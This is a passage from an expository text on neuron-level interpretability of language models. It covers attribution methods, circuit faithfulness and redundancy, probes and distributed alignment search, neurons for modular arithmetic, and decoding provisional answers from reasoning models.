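Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation estimates how much the output would change if the activation fell to zero. When researchers have a contrasting prompt, they instead multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but gated neurons make the relationship nonlinear.

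Suppose an earlier neuron with activation *a* gives a gated neuron a gate input of 2*a* and an up input of *a*. When *a* is 2, the inputs are 4 and 2, as in the example that introduced gated neurons, and the gated neuron's activation is 7.86. If *a* were zero, that activation would be zero, so the earlier neuron's true effect on the gated neuron is 7.86.

The gradient at *a* = 2 is 8.14, so activation times gradient gives 16.3, about twice the true effect. Both inputs grow with *a*, so the curve steepens as *a* rises, and the slope at *a* = 2 is greater than the average slope. The score can also be far too low. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the input's score is zero even though the input produced the rise.

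They proposed integrated gradients, which uses the average gradient along the way from a baseline to the actual value:

score = *a* × (average gradient between 0 and *a*)

The average slope times the distance equals the total change, so the score is exactly 7.86. In practice, the analyst averages the slope over a limited number of points, and each point needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points, the last at *a* = 2, the score is 8.68.

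RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats the curved parts of the network as constants, fixed at the values they have on the input being studied. SiLU(*z*) is *z* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is 0.982 when *z* is 4. With that factor frozen, the gated neuron becomes

activation = 0.982 × 2*a* × *a*

Activation times gradient now gives 15.7, exactly twice the true effect, because *a* appears twice in the product. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, which gives a score of 7.86. Arora and colleagues prove that this rule preserves the total credit passed back through a gated MLP.

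RelP also freezes the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. As a result, it gives no credit to a neuron whose only role is to change where a later attention head attends.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested how well two methods estimate the effect of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts about who gave something to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient method and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Both methods scored whole layers at each position, so the results are only indirect evidence about single neurons.

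### Credit is not the same as the effect of removal

Suppose two earlier neurons feed the gated neuron, one supplying the gate input and the other the up input. The half rule gives each a score of 3.93. But removing either one brings the activation to zero, so each has an ablation effect of the full 7.86. Unlike attribution scores, which divide up a total, ablation effects can add up to more or less than the total.

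Dividing the credit is partly a matter of convention. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while another well-known method gives half to each. They also criticise the family of methods that RelP comes from, because these methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

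The choice of method strongly affects which neurons are selected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected neurons for the same tasks with RelP and with a version of integrated gradients. The number of neurons selected by both methods, divided by the number selected by either, was only 0.16. Two lists of 100 neurons with that overlap would share about 28. High-scoring neurons are therefore better treated as candidates for ablation than as an explanation of the output.

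An advantage of attribution over tuning curves and verbal descriptions is that it scores a neuron on one input at a time, so it need not average over situations in which the neuron does different things. If a neuron contributes 10 units on one prompt in 20 and nothing on the rest, its average score is 0.5. An analyst who saw only that average might discard the neuron, but the individual scores show which prompts it contributes to.

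Many studies combine neurons' scores across examples to get one circuit for a whole task, which can remove most of the neurons in each example's circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples made up a median of about 4% of each example's circuit.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement. "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". The model has to match the verb to the first noun and ignore the second. The measure *m* is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, which are the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities.

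For each of four sentence structures, the researchers averaged the attribution scores over 300 pairs of sentences. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activity and measured the result on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The two standard measures are

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit only) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)]

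completeness = [*m*(model without circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every unit under study is at its average. Suppose that *m* is 4.5 in the full model, 0.5 with nothing, 4.1 with only the circuit and 0.9 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

Using integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. A neuron's output vector has 4,096 entries, few of which are likely to be exactly zero, so describing the neuron's contribution can take thousands of output units but only one activation. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

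With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. That is less than 0.05% of the model's neurons, even counting only those at a single position. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behaviour in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model. They followed an earlier study's setup, and according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work of this kind measured outputs instead of activations. That choice probably explains much of the difference in neuron counts.

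Arora and colleagues also examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the first noun and the preposition after it, the circuit mostly used neurons in the middle layers that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Just before the verb, it used neurons in the last few layers that respond to whether the verb is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. Other neurons are harder to summarise. For example, one in layer 30 activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

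This is strong evidence that neurons can be efficient coordinates for a grammatical choice. It is less informative about the rest of the prediction, because the measure compares only two verbs. A circuit that favoured "does" over "do" by the right amount could score perfectly even if it made an unrelated word the most likely prediction. The circuit also includes only MLP neurons, so it does not describe how attention carries the noun's number to the position before the verb.

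### Connections between neurons

A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, which are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored the connections between them. Keeping about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of just over 80%. A diagram with that many connections is too large for a person to read, although a person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon.

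The scores for connections depend on how the analyst treats indirect effects. Suppose neuron 1's only effect is to activate neuron 2, which raises the score for "are" by 4 units. If the analyst lets gradients pass through neuron 2, both neurons get 4 units of credit for the same effect. Blocking that route gives neuron 2 all 4 units and neuron 1 none. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) concludes that neither choice is clearly unbiased, and uses the scores only to find candidates for causal tests. Arora and colleagues got better results for connections by blocking the indirect routes.

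In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) studied how many earlier units a single neuron depends on in four GPT-2 models and a small Qwen model. They kept the most relevant 5% of a neuron's inputs from earlier neurons and attention outputs, and set the rest to their averages. In most layers, the result still distinguished well between when the neuron was active and when it wasn't.

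A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 such inputs, so even 5% is about 2,150. Only a fraction of those are active on any given text, so explaining one output takes fewer inputs than explaining the neuron in general. The experiment shows only that the selected inputs are sufficient, and other selections might work equally well.

### From Dallas to Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that answers in steps has to identify Texas before it reaches Austin. Arora and colleagues traced this question, one of 50 of the same form, in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost everything, then kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five next tokens, which left 257 neurons.

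From these, the researchers hand-picked 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the steps that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model by using learned features instead of neurons.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. The sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions.

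The changes in the answer are good evidence that the model represents Texas as a step toward answering Austin and that these neurons take part. But choosing the neurons by hand makes the explanation look tidier than the full circuit. The 23 neurons are 9% of those that passed the threshold, and the researchers already knew which steps to look for. Some labels are also inexact, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The changes show that the 23 neurons influence the answer, but not that they could produce it without the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group them.

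### Finding groups that recur

Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, looked for groups without choosing a task first. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of about ten million passages, score the neurons at the final token by activation times gradient, ignoring the sign, and record the top five in each layer. The output in question is the log probability of the model's most likely next token.
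2. Connect two neurons if they appear among the top scorers together much more often than chance would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups with a standard algorithm for finding densely connected clusters, at six levels of coarseness.
4. Test each group of up to 128 neurons on new passages.

The second step has to allow for how often each neuron appears. Suppose one neuron is a top scorer on 10,000 of ten million passages and another on 20,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together about 20 times, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Appearing together 60 times is then about nine standard deviations above chance, which would pass the researchers' threshold of eight.

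For the fourth step, the researchers ran three ablations in the same layers and compared the model's predictions with the originals by KL divergence:

| Test | What the ablation removes | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Every other neuron in those layers | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Every neuron in those layers | At least 0.7 |

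The second and third tests leave intact a few neurons that are important on a large share of all passages. The third test is needed because some layers barely affect some predictions. In such a layer, the prediction would be preserved whether only the group was kept or no neurons were kept at all.

The thresholds are fairly loose. If the model is choosing between two words and gives one a 90% probability, a KL divergence of 0.2 allows that probability to fall to about 62%. A divergence of 0.7 requires a fall to about 34%. A group can therefore pass the sufficiency test while noticeably changing the model's confidence.

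The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are the clearest case. The group they belong to passed the tests on 20,339 passages, 99.7% of which ended in "an", and the algorithm found this pattern without being told to look for it. The researchers then sampled 8,000 passages ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. So the group accounts for nearly everything those six layers contribute to the choice of the next word.

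### Why removing one neuron at a time misses the group

When Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons, removing any one barely changed the prediction, but removing all six made it collapse. An analyst who removed one neuron at a time might conclude that the computation is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, even though six are enough to describe it.

The researchers call this redundant voting. Suppose that each of six neurons adds 2 to the score for words beginning with a vowel, that the score without them is −4, and that the probability of such a word is 1 / (1 + e^−score). With all six neurons, the score is 8 and the probability is 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 99.8%, because the other five still bring the score to 6. Removing all six lowers it to 1.8%.

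In this example, the score falls by 2 with each removal, so an analyst who measured scores instead of probabilities would detect every unit's contribution. Measuring scores doesn't help if another part of the model takes over when a unit is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in many later layers of different models. Part of this compensation comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have added.

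Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

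Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit if the analyst examines only the intact model. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be the same. The backup becomes visible only when something else is missing. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a unit grows once the main units are gone. For two units, the part of the damage that neither causes alone is

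interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

When Shilov and colleagues removed the "an" neurons in layers 5 and 14 together, the divergence rose from 0.06 to 0.65. Each removal alone accounts for at most 0.01 of that 0.59 rise, so at least 0.57 comes from the interaction between them.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, from 2025, compares such cases to logic gates. The table shows what happens to an output that depends on two neurons in different ways:

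| How the neurons combine | One removed | Both removed | Only one restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | Output lost | Output lost | Output still lost |
| Either is enough (OR) | Output kept | Output lost | Output returns |
| Each adds half | Half lost | Output lost | Half returns |

Redundant neurons show up clearly in the last column but not in the first. In the "an" group, restoring only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, undoes most of the damage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that a search using removal alone cannot fully recover OR gates. Repeated searches with some methods also returned different circuits, which varied less when the search could detect all three kinds of gate. Redundancy may therefore be one reason different attribution methods select such different neurons.

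A faithful circuit can still be badly incomplete. Keeping only the two "an" neurons in layers 5 and 14 gives a divergence of 0.07, nearly as good as keeping all six. But removing those two gives a divergence of only 0.65, so the other four still produce most of the behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed a stricter definition of completeness to catch such cases, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit's units is removed from both. A circuit of 200 neurons has about 10^60 subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

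Testing every pair is also impractical, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons. Shilov and colleagues avoid this search by looking for neurons that score highly on the same passages. This works for redundant neurons that are all active at once, but it could miss a fully dormant backup neuron, whose score could be zero.

Other groups are much less redundant. Seven neurons in four layers help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. When all the other neurons in those layers are removed, the divergence is only 0.05, but removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises it to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would find that neuron. An analyst can't know in advance which kind of group a behaviour depends on, so a small effect from removing one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in the behaviour.

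### How much the groups cover

At least one group passed the three tests on 10.3% of new passages. This only partially explains those predictions, because a group needed to pass in just one layer to count. One group passed in at least four layers together on 8.7% of passages, and in at least 12 on 3.3%. Groups of 16 or fewer neurons accounted for much of the 10.3%, passing in at least one layer on about 6.7% of passages.

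Some passages could be covered by chance, because the researchers tried thousands of groups and, for each group, many combinations of layers. To get a baseline, they ran a separate comparison on one million passages, in which they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. This preserved each group's size, its layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of passages, compared with 9.94% for the real groups.

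The real groups cover about 3.4 times as many passages as the shuffled ones, a difference of about seven percentage points. This is good evidence that the groupings reflect how the model works. But the shuffled result also suggests that a good part of the coverage doesn't depend on finding the right group. For example, a neuron that is important on its own could help several groups pass.

Coverage also fell, to between 2.5% and 2.8%, when the researchers selected neurons by the size of their activations and ignored gradients. This was slightly below the coverage of the shuffled groups. Strong activations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons worked together to produce an output, though they may be a good guide to what a neuron responds to.

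Most of the groups do fairly simple things. The researchers had a language model classify the groups found at one level of coarseness. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42% of them, and another 20% lowered the probability of a particular word. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the groups but 15% of the passages covered. Retrieving facts and calculating accounted for about 3% of the passages covered, or about 0.2% of all passages, since groups at that level covered 5.7% of the total. The labels are approximate, but the evidence is much stronger for agreement and set phrases than for reasoning.

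Several features of the method limit its coverage:

- It examines only the final token. To answer "2+5=", the model may use some neurons at the earlier numbers and others at the equals sign, and the method can't connect them.
- At each level of coarseness, a neuron can belong to only one group. A neuron that takes part in two computations therefore ends up in one group or the other. Combining six levels allows some overlap, and raised coverage from 5.7% to 10.3%.
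- The groups depend on the text used to find them. Half of it was educational web pages, and the rest mostly Wikipedia and mathematics. A behaviour that rarely appears there may leave too few examples to form a group.

Nearly 90% of the passages remain unexplained, but their computations may not be too distributed for neuron-level analysis. The model may have used a small group that the method missed, or a group of 150 neurons that exceeded the size limit. Redundancy can also hide a group. If a dormant backup takes over when the group is removed, the prediction barely changes, so the group fails the necessity test even though the prediction normally depends on it.

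There may also be no small group to find. Some predictions might depend on thousands of neurons, each making a small contribution. Or the model might use a small set of neurons on every passage, but a different set each time. The low overlap between examples in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the second possibility plausible.

To separate these explanations, researchers could look for the smallest set of neurons that passes the same tests on each unexplained passage, whether or not that set recurs in other passages. If most of these sets were small, neurons would be a good basis for explaining single outputs, even where no reusable group exists. If most contained thousands of neurons, the case for a different basis would be much stronger.

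## Decoding from a model's whole activity

If a prediction depends on thousands of neurons, listing them explains little. Researchers can instead decode information from a layer's activity as a whole, much as neuroscientists decode a decision from many cells at once. These methods don't favour neurons over other directions in activation space, so they provide a partly independent check on neuron-level results.

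### Probes and their controls

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, like the linear decoders for cortical cells, but its input is usually the residual stream at one layer and one token. The researcher fits the weights on labeled examples and then measures the probe's accuracy on new ones.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it can usually fit 4,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Testing on new inputs reveals some of this memorisation, but not if the same words appear in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in 2019 that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn those labels only by memorising words. If a probe for nouns is 95% accurate and the same kind of probe is 90% accurate on the random labels, the first result is weak evidence that the model represents nouns.

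Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) review several other controls in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. One measures how much the model's activity helps describe the labels, instead of only whether a probe can fit them. Another, amnesic probing, removes the decoded information from the activity and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. As a control for negative results, researchers can add a weak artificial signal to the activity and check that the probe detects it.

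Of these controls, only removing the information tests whether the model uses it.

### Swapping part of the activity

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, also tests use. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as expected. The part is a subspace, which consists of all the combinations of a few directions. If *h*ₒ is the activity on the original prompt and *h*꜀ the activity on the other prompt, the new activity is

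*h* = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*꜀ − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

The columns of *R* are the directions, which are perpendicular to each other, and *R*ᵀ*h* gives the activity's coordinates along them. The formula replaces only those few coordinates.

For example, in cells A and B, which mixed value and choice, an offer of value 2 and a choice of left gave the point (20, 15). An offer of value 4 and a choice of right would give (18, 29). If we copy only the component along the value direction, 0.6A + 0.8B, from the second point into the first, we get (26, 23), which is the activity for an offer of value 4 and a choice of left.

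DAS finds the directions by starting from a guess and adjusting *R*, with the model's weights frozen, until the swap produces the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. For example, replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should produce "December". Researchers measure success by how often the swap produces the predicted answer on new pairs of prompts.

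### Swaps that work through dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a successful swap can be misleading. Suppose a layer's activity has two relevant coordinates. The first is +1 on prompts about the Eiffel Tower and −1 on prompts about the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on both, but raising it to 1 would make later layers output "Paris". Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the answer.

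But DAS can combine them into the direction (0.71, 0.71). The activity is (1, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) on the Colosseum prompt, so they differ by 1.41 along this direction. Moving the Colosseum activity by that amount along the direction gives (0, 1), and the model now answers "Paris". The swap has activated a pathway that is normally dormant on both prompts.

MLP neurons have many directions of activity in which this can happen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down projection turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 dimensions of a layer's hidden activity have no effect on its output. In a task where the model has to choose the right name, Makelov and colleagues found such a misleading direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing. They also found misleading directions in fact recall, which may explain why researchers can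 edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeat the swap. In the example, that leaves only the second coordinate, which is the same on both prompts, so the effect disappears. Another check is to swap the whole layer. If this has no effect, but swapping one direction has a large effect, the direction's effect probably depends on separating it from something that normally cancels it.

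Single neurons can have this problem too. If two neurons always have equal activations and opposite output vectors, their contributions cancel, but swapping the activation of just one changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they used DAS to find a subspace there that fit what researchers already knew about the circuit.

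### From a subspace to 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied DAS to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B to study questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They trained it separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=", with 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and 512 more for testing. For each task they looked for three variables at the final token: the starting point (August), the number to add (six) and the answer (February). The best subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions.

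The important step was the MLP in layer 18. Just before it, swapping the starting month produced the predicted answer 93% of the time, and swapping the number to add did so 98% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked 85% of the time. The other tasks followed a similar pattern, although in ordinary sums the two inputs were only partly separable even before the MLP.

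Swaps between tasks showed that the model was doing ordinary addition rather than counting around a cycle of twelve months. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. When the researchers copied the answer from a month question into a sum, the model gave the plain total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct total 63% of the time, so many of its errors came from converting the total into a month.

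The model represents the total as positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. The numbers 14 and 24 are both at 144° on the circle with period 10, so this circle gives the last digit. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than months or weekdays.

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's output vector *w* lay within the subspace for the answer:

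overlap = length of *R*ᵀ*w* / length of *w*

A random vector's overlap with a 16-dimensional subspace would be about √(16 / 4,096), or 0.06. For ordinary sums, 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 had an overlap above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The sets for hours, months and weekdays had 26, 16 and 15 neurons, and all but one of those neurons were among the 28.

They then set either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero:

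| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of what this MLP contributes. The attention heads and the other 31 MLPs were left intact, so the neurons are not the model's whole mechanism for addition. Nobody has yet explained how later layers turn 14 into February. Most of the extra errors on sums involved large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. For weekdays, the researchers recovered totals that were off by four from the usual numbering of the days, and they don't fully understand how the model numbers them.

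### What the 28 neurons do

Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the total increases, and the neurons fall into groups that share a period. One neuron with a period of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, and its responses to months follow the same pattern. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate it most could easily think it was polysemantic. But it has a simple tuning curve when plotted against the total, like the premotor cells that looked irregular until researchers plotted their activity against the decision variable.

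Gating helps the neurons combine the two inputs. In 17 of the 28, the gate responds mainly to the starting hour and the up input to the number of hours to add, or the reverse. The activation is then a product of a function of one input and a function of the other. Adding two angles requires products like these:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

No single neuron produces the total. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron with a period of 5 adds to the residual stream along its own fixed line, and the sum of these contributions points to the angle for 22 on a circle. Groups of neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. Removing only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even totals shifts probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers. The addition is distributed across neurons, but it can still be described well in terms of individual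 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether simple attribution would find the same neurons. They scored the neurons in layer 18 by activation times gradient on 256 prompts per task and took the 40 with the highest average scores. These included 17 of the 28 neurons for sums, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random would include, on average, only 0.08 of the neurons for sums.

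Attribution still missed 11 of the 28 neurons in the reference set, and 23 of its top 40 neurons for sums were not in that set. Neither list is ground truth. DAS selected neurons that write to a particular subspace, while attribution selected neurons that affect the most likely next token, and these can include neurons that have nothing to do with the total.

The overlap is nevertheless good evidence for neurons as units, because DAS does not favour them. A search restricted to neurons can only return neurons, but DAS searched every direction in the residual stream. The subspace it found could have received small contributions from thousands of neurons, with none standing out. The subspace also showed what the MLP passes on, while the neurons showed how the MLP computes it. Arithmetic may be a favourable case, though, since it needs exact answers and its variables are easy to specify in advance.

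### Curved representations

A single direction works well for a quantity that only goes up or down, but less well for weekdays, which form a cycle. If the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and only the second coordinate distinguishes them. Identifying every day reliably requires both coordinates.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature for a place's latitude and longitude might be reducible, because the two could vary independently. The researchers grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found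 few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers moved the starting day to a new position on its circle and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

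Feucht and colleagues could not find a circle of weekdays or months at the final token in layer 18, where the addition takes place. The circle appeared reliably at that token only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the day itself, before the model copied the day to the end of the prompt. The circle can carry the day to the calculation without performing the addition.

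In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found curves that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict where a line should break in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, but it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve. Learned features each cover one stretch of the curve, as place cells in the hippocampus each cover one part of a room. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much space remains on the line. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and compared them to visual illusions.

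A neuron-level account could capture part of this. Suppose eight neurons respond to counts near 10, 20, 30, and so on up to 80. Each has a clear label and a bell-shaped response, and together they cover the whole range. But a list of these neurons doesn't show that the eight lie on one curve, or that a single twist acts on all of them. If the list included connections, the twist would appear as many separate weights. The units in the study were learned features, so the study doesn't show whether individual neurons divide up the count this neatly.

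The addition neurons' output vectors explain how the neurons reach a total, which labels such as "period 5" don't, because one can add the vectors and see which angle they point to together. Neurons can therefore be adequate coordinates for a curved representation, provided that the account includes how their outputs combine.

### Provisional answers in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them time to change their minds. The simplest way to follow this is to interrupt them, as neuroscientists did when they removed the moving dots and made a monkey answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models after every sentence of reasoning and forced an answer. For Qwen3-4B they found:

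| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per question | Changes after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 19% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The filter counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. With this filter, the answer changed in 32% of queries overall, but that average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The rate was about 76% for mathematics problems and 1% for tool choices.

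Datta and colleagues treat the brief changes as local instability. In cortex, filtering out brief changes mainly removes decoder noise. In the multiple-choice task, however, they recorded the model's most probable option, which would be the same if they repeated the interruption at the same point. The brief changes are therefore real properties of the model, although the interruption may have produced them. If the last sentence discussed option B, for example, stopping there could temporarily favour B. The alternation in orbitofrontal cortex was also brief, and it predicted slow responses and worse choices, so discarding brief changes could discard signs of deliberation.

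Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change of answer. Using a probe to decide when to stop saved about 500 tokens per question with less than a 2% drop in accuracy, so much of the later reasoning was probably unnecessary on these tasks, even if the model was using it to confirm its answer.

### Reading the answer without interrupting

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers, probes, and a separate model that read the reasoning and reported whether it had indicated an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on a single token's activity did little better than chance. Probes that took a learned weighted average over all the tokens so far did much better, which suggests that only some tokens carry information about the answer.

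On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often identify the final answer near the start, well before it was clear from the text. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, while DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy from reading the text rose at almost the same rate as accuracy from the probes.

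The probes also detected changes in the model's answer. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it reached 90%. At step 38 the text mentioned a difference in Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Across the MMLU questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up about 2% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90%, and 4.5% in the others. However, harder questions could explain both the lower confidence and the extra reconsideration.

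It is less clear whether the probe's output or the text changes first. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations in the text were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the text tended to change before the probe's output did. The results also varied with the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. They support the claim that models change their minds, but not a general rule that the change happens inside the model before it appears in the text.

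### The next word and the final answer

A probe for the answer may instead detect the word the model is about to write. To distinguish the two, Han and colleagues trained one probe to identify the next option the text would mention and another to identify the final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles and examined the token just before the model first named a wrong option, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one.

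On 353 puzzles, the first probe identified the upcoming option 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. The second identified the final answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. The second probe was sensitive enough to detect an artificial answer signal at a tenth of its full strength, but the model's own signal might take a different form. Accuracy for the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model stated it to 86% one token before. A researcher who trained only the second probe might mistake that rise for the point when the model chose its answer.

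A signal that predicts the next word is therefore not necessarily a decision about the answer, just as a signal for a monkey's next eye movement is not necessarily the monkey's judgement.

The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where a probe that drew on all the earlier tokens decoded the final answer more easily than the next option mentioned. The model, the task and the probe all differed, so Han and colleagues could not identify the reason. Perhaps a model can often recall an MMLU answer at once but has to work through the puzzles in writing.

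A correct prediction of the final answer can differ from the answer the model would give now. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an answer forced at the current step would be correct from the chance that the eventual answer will be. These might be 40% and 80% if the model tends to correct its mistakes later. The first is expected to rise as reasoning continues, but the second already includes that expected improvement, so it changes only when something unexpected happens.

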